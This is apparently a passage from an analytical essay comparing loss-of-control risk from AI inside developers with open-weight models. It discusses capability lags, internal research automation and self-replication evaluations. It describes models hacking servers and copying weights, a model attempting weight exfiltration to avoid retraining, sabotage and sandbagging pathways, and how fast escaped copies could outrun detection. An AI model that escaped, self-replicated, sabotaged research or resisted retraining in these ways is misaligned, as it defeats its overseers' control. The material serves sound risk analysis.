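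*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 follow-up by the same author, quotes a bolder version of the argument from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo imagined a minor lab releasing an open model in 2028 that was as good as the best closed model of February 2027. By then, he thought, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably discover any terrorist group that used the open model to build a biological weapon. He was not confident about this, but he thought that even *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, would no longer be so threatening, because the superintelligences would know how to stop it or limit the damage.

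The follow-up objects that this defence seems to require watching most users of open models worldwide, a requirement *AI 2027* never mentions. No single country could impose such surveillance on the others, and the author doubts that anyone should want it. The timing is also doubtful, because models have already begun to offer some help with biological weapons and the superintelligent defenders don't exist yet.

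Hostile governments could also use open models, and they are much harder to stop than a small group of terrorists. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* points to North Korea, Iran and Russia, each of which might never train a frontier model but could combine an open model one year behind the frontier with its own army, hackers and computers.

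The defence works best against an AI or a group that needs a long time to grow, because a stronger rival can then outcompete it. It works less well against an attack that only has to succeed once. It also assumes that the defenders can trust their own AIs. If the models at the strongest company were quietly sabotaging its research, as Hubinger fears, the company would be poorly placed to defend against anyone else's models. People who rank open models second because of this defence therefore have a strong reason to rank AI inside the developer first.

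Governments could block releases that companies wouldn't hold back themselves, but the post's author saw no sign that they had committed to do so. SB-1047, the California bill that Shlegeris had watched experts disagree about, would have placed relatively modest requirements on open models. But Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called it an attack on open source, and an alliance including IBM, Meta, Intel and AMD raised similar concerns. A law to block dangerous open models would have to take effect in many countries before those models caught up with closed ones, which they trail by only months.

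The companies' positions do not settle the question. Astral Codex Ten calls Anthropic the most notable absence from a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic said that it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Anthropic did not say what should happen then.

None of the post's commenters argued that governments would act in time. One thought governments should shut down all frontier AI development immediately, which would take far more political will than a ban on releases. Another suggested that governments might not need to keep every set of weights private, because weights have limited use without chips.

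### What a shortage of chips protects against

The argument about chips comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that borrows from the history of weapons control. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, explains that states could keep advanced AI from terrorists by tracking high-end AI chips, stopping smugglers from supplying rogue actors, and protecting the weights of the most advanced models. One commenter reads the paper as assuming that nobody can prevent major states from building or stealing frontier AI. The remaining barrier is inference compute, since open release gives weaker groups the weights but not the chips to run them.

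In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a review of the paper, Zvi argues that if AI could do most jobs, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much inference it could run, much as it depends on labour today. (MAIM is the paper's name for deterrence between superpowers.) A group with a downloaded model and a few dozen chips would be like a very small country. This supports Greenblatt's view that an escaped AI, which ran a few dozen copies of itself in the earlier example, would struggle against a large developer.

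But the commenter who raised the argument also saw that it has a limit, because a model needs only a trivial amount of compute to give clear instructions for a dangerous weapon and help a bit when something goes wrong in the laboratory.

Another example with invented numbers shows the size of the difference. Models produce text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Suppose an attacker asks 20,000 questions and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, for a total of 40 million. One machine producing 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about 11 hours. Suppose a bid for global power, by contrast, needs 3,000 such machines for a year. If chip controls worked so well that nobody outside the large companies and major states could get more than one machine, the bid for power would take 3,000 years, but the attacker would still have all the answers by the next day.

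An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model's answers, and even a well-organised group can fall short of its aims. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, put a great deal of work into making the nerve agent sarin before releasing it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people, about as many as a single gunman might kill. Even if better advice had made it ten times as deadly, it would have been nowhere near a global catastrophe.

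Diseases are more worrying than nerve gas because they spread by themselves. The follow-up post reports that leading closed models outperformed virologists at answering questions about practical laboratory problems. It also quotes a study in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, judged language models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices develop biological weapons. Neither finding shows that a novice with an open model can make such a weapon. But if novices become able to, a shortage of chips will do very little to stop them.

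Getting weapons advice from an AI is a form of misuse, so that risk alone can't show that an uncontrolled AI is more dangerous outside a company than inside one. But an escaped AI might combine the dangers of weapons knowledge and loss of control. It could spend months earning money and recruiting people to run a laboratory, providing the patience and planning that most would-be attackers lack. It would need more compute than someone asking for instructions, but far less than a company doing AI research.

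Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of the company that trained it. It acquires money and hardware, uses people, most of whom don't know what they are working for, and eventually arranges the release of an engineered virus. Sable starts out weak compared with its developer, and the escape matters because it gives Sable time to grow stronger unobserved. As with *AI 2027*, the story isn't evidence of how likely these events are.

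### Escape during a pause

Leike expected an escaped model to become outdated as better models overtook it, but that wouldn't happen during a pause in AI development. His prediction is therefore much less reassuring given Greenblatt's concession that an escaped AI could make a pause unworkable.

An open-weight model that could do AI research would also make a pause hard to enforce. Inspectors could visit the large data centres, but they couldn't find everyone who had the file. How long a pause would last depends partly on how much compute lies outside the agreement. If progress depended only on compute, people outside with 1% of the world's supply would need a century to make the progress the whole world would make in a year. With 20%, they would need five years. Better methods could shorten both times. A pause therefore needs control over chips as well as weights, especially if capable models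 are already public.

Greenblatt also concedes that one more escaped copy adds less danger where similar weights are already public or widely stolen. But such a world may still be dangerous overall, since some of the escaped AI's competitors for money and chips may be criminals or other rogue AIs. Greenblatt would also still prefer that people, rather than the AI itself, control the copies. The main danger could therefore lie outside the companies even if preventing the next escape had become less urgent.

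### The case for open release

Closed models have dangers of their own, so none of this shows that companies should keep their weights private. Zuckerberg argues that outsiders can examine an open model, and that open-source software has historically been more secure for this reason. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads code. But researchers who have the weights can retrain the model, study its internal workings and repeat one another's experiments without asking the developer's permission.

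Open release also limits what a few companies can do with their position. If a company raises its prices, withdraws a model or turns users away, as happened to the defenders at Hugging Face, people can use an open model instead. Even the critic of the "labs problem" view calls open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods. In the 2026 follow-up, the same writer describes open models as one of the few checks on the leading companies' power and says losing them would be tragic.

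*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, makes the strongest claim about power. It argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, rules meant to make the models themselves safe, rather than to govern how people use them, could give a few organisations so much more power than everyone else that society is destroyed. On this argument, more powerful AI makes openness more important, because the people controlling a closed model would have so much to gain from abusing it.

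Some supporters of open release also have money at stake. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Zuckerberg has since written a manifesto expressing surprise that many AI developers talk so much about doom. His policy proposals closely fit Meta's commercial interests. For instance, he wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which would help Meta's open-weight models compete with Chinese ones. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, though the argument about concentrated power doesn't depend on who makes it.

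Compute is a harder problem for that argument. If a shortage of chips stops a small group with an open model from taking over the world, it also stops the group from being much of a counterweight to a company with a hundred thousand accelerators. Open weights could still help universities, smaller companies and governments that have substantial hardware of their own. They let people with little hardware use a model independently for everyday tasks and inspect what it does, but they don't give those people equal power.

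Both sides warn about irreversible steps. A company that publishes a dangerous model can't recall it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warns that the effects of restricting model development may also be irreversible, because those who gain power from the restrictions could use it to keep them in place. Unlike a release, a restriction can have an expiry date, but the date only helps if those who benefit from the restriction still lack the power to extend it when that date arrives.

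## Measured differences between internal, public and open-weight models

The view that loss of control is mainly a problem for the labs depends on how far the best closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. Several groups measure that lead in months. They can only test models that outsiders can use, so their figures leave out any models the companies run privately. Most of what is known about those models comes from the companies.

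### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January.

To calculate the four-month lag, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

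This is a generous test, since an open model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points suggests a similar lag. The best score on the index rose from 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes a little over seven months.

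Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The change from three months to four is smaller than the difference between the results of Epoch's generous and strict tests, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

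The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted to. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counted only up to an open model's release. By this method, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had the same score. Epoch's average is higher partly because it includes the days spent waiting for the next open model. Neither figure measures how far ahead the best closed model is in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

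General scores can hide differences in the abilities that people worry about most. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks are suitable for someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

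The upper end comes from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers. Its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

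AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The ranges are closer to what an escaped AI would have to do, though, while the short tasks are closer to the help a criminal might ask for. The ranges also had no defenders, so the results make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so their results may understate what they can do.

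Their safeguards did little to stop AISI. When V4-Pro refused a few tasks, AISI asked again. At advertised prices, a long run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs may not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

GLM-5.2's four-month lag puts it level with the closed models of February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jumps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, from the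 Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

Newer estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Epoch found a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. Open models may have fallen further behind after the jumps in April, or the groups may have measured different things.

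A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch's researchers gave Firefox security fixes to GLM-5.3 after the fixes were public but before they had reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Models that only the developer can use

The best closed model in these comparisons is always one that outsiders could test, so the developer may have a better one internally. Nobody appears to publish regular comparisons of the best internal and public models, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

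OpenAI's o3 is an early example. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI published the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. That gap of almost four months is as long as Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag. OpenAI may have kept changing the model during that time, so it held back the exact version it released for at most that long.

Anthropic's research staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company asked 130 of them how much it increased their output, according to the gentic.news summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AISI dates the model's jump in hacking ability to April. Anthropic's staff were therefore at least a few weeks ahead of most outsiders, though the poll does not show when they started using the model.

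OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally for more than six weeks before it began a limited release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes training experiments on Astra-class models from 20 July, and AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the limited release began on 3 September. Most of the experiments before 6 August tested new safety and security measures, so they are weak evidence of when staff started relying on Astra for their ordinary work.

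Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was not released to the public as planned. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI had meant to release it in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a model protects the public from one danger, but it also makes internal and public models harder to compare, because outsiders can't tell how capable the shelved model is or whether staff still use it.

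Even publicly known unreleased systems can be missing from the figures. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which the company described in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. The known cases are also a poor sample, because companies mostly choose which internal models to discuss, so an average of them would have little meaning.

Companies have much of the data that a proper series would need. OpenAI keeps its own version of the ECI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that by this version the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a hidden lead. Anthropic has a capability index too, but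 Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't work either. Measuring the gap would require running the same tests on internal and public models at the same time.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on the work that AI does in their own research. All of them are self-reported.

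Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

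Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. These records are better evidence of who did the work than of how carefully anyone supervised it. The levels also exaggerate small changes. If AI improves slightly at many tasks just below AL4, they can all reach that level in the same month. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could reproduce the index, with outside validation. Reproducing it would at least show whether the method gives sensible results elsewhere.

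Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time in August. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of all Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. The higher share is good news if the AIs do the work honestly, but it also means they would have plenty of opportunities for the sabotage Hubinger worries about.

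OpenAI claimed in its September report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person in the research organisation worked. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, according to the iXBT article.

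eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the research. An agent can run all night and produce something that nobody uses. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than ever in August, but they had more chips too, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update, with data up to October, estimated how often agents completed a researcher's task on their own:

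| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. For the September report, OpenAI had used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail, success rates would rise even if the agents didn't improve. The table would understate the agents' improvement if staff gave them harder work as they got better.

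OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to team size, and 60 people with agents produced as much as 100 without, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough estimate based on a hypothetical question, but it is far below the multiples for running time. Researchers who worked on safety and the later stages of training said that people came up with all the main ideas behind recent Astra models. Some who worked on the earlier stage said they had developed ideas jointly with an agent.

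Evidence from outside is more limited. Anthropic notes that AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved nearly perfect scores fifteen months later, but a system reproducing a paper is working towards a known answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they fit OpenAI's finding that agents do much better at some parts of research than others.

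METR has checked Anthropic's evidence twice. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) faulted the staff survey in the company's February risk report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It also thought the report overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

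METR estimated, from an examination between August and October, that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to the website Globaia, the estimate compares Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks with its own pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up in October, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The AI mostly helped researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

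Researchers' productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress, because a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for chips to run experiments. The median respondent in Anthropic's March poll thought that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much help as it observed, which would mean a multiple of around forty. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts both numbers. It guesses that progress would double if researchers did everything about five times as fast, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as giving about eight. By either figure, a real fourfold gain would already be a very big deal. METR's later estimate fits five or eight better than forty, unless the agents had become several times more helpful by October. However,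 progress on well-specified tasks may be faster than progress overall.

### From months behind to ability behind

A lag in months matters more when progress is fast. METR's *time horizon* makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, timed by how long a human professional needs, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that the leader's time horizon doubles every *T* months, and that a follower reaches each level *L* months later. The leader has then had *L*/*T* more doublings, so its time horizon is longer by a factor of

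2^(L/T).

In 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Growth has since become faster. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives time horizons of 1.5 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in 2026. That is three doublings in a year, or a doubling time (*T*) of four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which makes *T* about 3.6 months.

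| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months (hypothetical) | 4 | 11 |

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months and the best public closed model can do a 12-hour task, an open model four months behind can do a 6-hour task, and one seven months behind can do a task of about three and a half hours. The closed model can therefore do tasks 2 times as long as the first open model can and 3.4 times as long as the second can. If the developer also has an internal model two months ahead of its public one, those factors rise to 2.8 and 4.8 for the internal model.

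These numbers are right only if *T* and *L* stay constant, although Epoch AI found that both its index and METR's time horizons had started to rise faster in 2024. The lag measured on a general index or in hacking must also be the same for long tasks, which AISI's ranges give some reason to doubt. An error that multiplied every time horizon by the same factor would not affect the numbers. But METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure, so nobody really knows the doubling time for the newest models.

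The factor matters most when AIs compete with each other, for instance in research or for money, because the leader's larger supply of chips would add to its advantage. The lag matters more for an attack that needs a fixed level of ability. If the first closed model at that level is released in January and the lag is four months, an open model reaches it in May, however much the closed models have improved by then. People would have four months to notice the danger, agree that it was real, and either strengthen hospitals and power grids or stop the open model's release. They would have six months if the developer had been using the closed model privately since November and had said so. A short lag therefore weakens the view that loss of control is mainly a problem for the labs, because that view assumes there is time to respond.

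Fast automation inside the companies strengthens that view because AIs would do more of the work that shapes the next models. It could also increase the leader's advantage. If automated research cut the doubling time for time horizons from four months to two, and open developers stayed four months behind, the leader's time horizon would be four times theirs instead of twice.

Open developers might not stay four months behind, though, because they can use AI in their research too. If everyone's progress became twice as fast, the leader's time horizon would still be twice that of open models, but the lag would shrink to two months, and everyone else would have half as long to prepare.

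## What tests and outside assessments show

A model that does well on research or hacking tasks may still be unable to escape and keep itself running. Researchers began testing this ability directly in 2023, when Megan Kinniment and colleagues published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four simple agents from the models of the time and gave them 12 tasks that a self-copying AI might need to do, from searching files for a password to phishing a particular person. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that their tests couldn't rule out that the next generation of models would be able to replicate autonomously.

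### Parts of the job and the whole job

UK AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, tests four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, starting the model on new hardware, and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time in 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, where passing meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

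Allowing ten attempts makes a model much more likely to pass. If a model succeeds in 7% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. It would pass by this standard despite failing 93% of attempts. A failed attempt has no consequences in a test, but outside one it might waste an AI's money or alert a defender.

In AISI figures reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining compute but were less consistent at other tasks. AISI later found that success in its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

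RepliBench scores each part separately, but an escaped AI would have to complete all of them in order. Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, therefore tested a longer sequence. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its agent program onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Successes out of all runs |
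|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% | 16 of 59 |

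The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, which stayed on their developers' servers, so they copied an open-weight model instead. Air and colleagues used the closed models to estimate how well open models might do once they catch up. The researchers also note that Qwen3.6-27B, small enough to run on a single chip, already matches GPT-5.4. That comparison is loose, because the open models could hand the copying to a second agent, while the closed ones did everything in one session. The samples are also small.

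The newer models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in, which were moving a very large file and getting the software to run. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. The servers were evidently too easy to show much about progress in hacking.

The results for Qwen3.5-122B show how far apart the parts and the whole can be. Of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, 30 gained full control of the server. Of those, 15 started the second agent, 12 of which found the model's files, and 9 of those copied the weights and got them running. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

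30/47 × 15/30 × 12/15 × 9/12 = 9/47, or about 19%.

The model succeeded at least half the time at every stage, yet it completed the whole sequence in fewer than one run in five.

### What the experimenters supplied

Headlines about AIs that replicate themselves can describe very different experiments. In a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which Air and colleagues summarise, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself onto another machine in 70% of runs. But the experimenters had already given it access to that machine, so its task was to install software there, which is routine work for a system administrator.

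Palisade's agents found the server's flaw, obtained login details and decided how to transfer the files themselves. But the researchers told them to do all this and named the server to attack. They also gave each server a single, fairly easy flaw and no defences, and put its login details within reach of anyone who exploited the flaw. Each server had the right chips and enough disk space, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an AI can also break into is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world. They didn't test whether a model could find such servers.

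In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B broke into three servers in turn, with each new copy attacking the next server. It spread from Canada to the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after one initial instruction and with no further human help. This shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In a larger series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates at three successive servers were 19%, 9% and 6%, excluding refusals. The researchers started each later stage from a working copy, so a chain with only one attempt at each server would get through all three about once in a thousand tries.

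An AI in the world could try more than once. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. That average is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so at the 6% rate a copy needs 17 attempts. Air and colleagues found that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take less than a day. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

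On these figures, the copies would spread faster than defenders could react, assuming each copy can find 17 suitable servers as poorly protected as those in the test. If defences cut the success rate to 0.1%, a copy would need about 1,000 attempts, or nearly six weeks at an hour each, and most companies would notice before then. The success rate on ordinary, defended servers therefore matters more than any figure in the table, but nobody has measured it.

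An AI could also rent hardware. Air and colleagues put the price of one suitable chip at $1 to $2 an hour, so running one copy of a small model continuously would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A person could easily pay that, but an AI without a person's help would have to earn or steal the money every month, and Palisade's test didn't include earning money.

The test is also weaker evidence about stolen or escaped frontier models than about open-weight ones. The Qwen weights were already public, and in some runs the agent, unprompted, downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. A closed model would first have to get its weights past its developer's security, and then find much more hardware. Air and colleagues suggest that it might avoid some of this by leaving a different, smaller model to carry on its work. The smaller model would be easier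 to run but less capable, and it might not share the original's aims.

### Whether a model would try

Palisade's agents copied themselves because somebody told them to. To escape on its own, an AI would also need the *propensity* to try without being told.

In some experiments, models have tried to copy out their own weights. Air and colleagues describe one in which researchers further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then made such attempts in 35–80% of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The experiment gave the model both a specific reason to leave and an opportunity to do so. AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models became much better at the tasks.

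It can also be hard to tell an attempt at self-replication from ordinary work. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to Kubernetes, a system engineers use to run programs across many machines and easily start extra copies of them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a related test, in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. Starting another copy may be a sensible way to do this, but it is more worrying if the agent exceeds a resource limit, ignores an instruction not to multiply, or hides what it has done.

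In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how much such studies can prove. They selected 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would apply in real use. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", their lowest category, because the only two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The evidence for strategic deception, which an AI would need in order to sabotage its developer's research, was broader, and they rated it "weakly plausible".

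These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Uuk and colleagues covered systems up to mid-2025, so Palisade's experiment isn't among the 19 studies. It might have changed the label for replication, but it would still have done poorly on realism. No study in the sample did well on realism, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous abilities responsibly could. For example, the most convincing test of whether an AI can survive on the internet would be to release it there.

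### Training an open model to be dangerous

Palisade didn't train any of its models for the task, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can. A test of the released version may therefore understate what a determined user could get the model to do.

In 2025 OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models before doing so. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles. They then compared it with other models.

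The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. The fine-tuned model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model for help and counting its refusals. Few attackers have OpenAI's skill or computing power, so the company's attempt was probably better than most that would follow. But OpenAI could use only the methods available in 2025, and, as with Llama 3, somebody might later find a cheap way to get more capability from the same weights.

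The comparison with other open models also has a weakness, because small increases in capability add up over successive releases. A developer can reasonably argue that a release does little harm if it adds little to what people can already download. But if each of ten releases were 10% more capable than the one before (an invented figure), the last would be about 2.6 times as capable as the model people started with, although every release had passed the same test. Comparing each model with a fixed limit, as OpenAI also did with its "High" level, avoids this problem.

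OpenAI's study was about misuse. It didn't test whether gpt-oss could support itself or spread, so it can't settle whether releasing such a model risks a loss of control.

### A company's case that its own model is safe

Much of the most detailed public evidence about AI inside the developer comes from companies' assessments of their own models. Anthropic (2025) published a trial report on Claude Opus 4, as practice for models capable enough that the company's own policy would require such a report. The report covered sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that an AI takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

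METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine pathways that Anthropic considered:

- doing safety research less well than it could, across the board (*sandbagging*)
- sabotaging particular safety research
- hiding flaws in code that later misaligned models could use
- corrupting the training data of later models
- leaking information to harm the developer
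- escaping and operating independently
- running a lasting rogue deployment inside the company
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments

Only one of the items on this list is an escape. Most of the others are things an AI could do while doing work people had given it, as in Hubinger's story about MAGMA. The list doesn't cover open-weight models because Anthropic was assessing a model whose weights it had not released.

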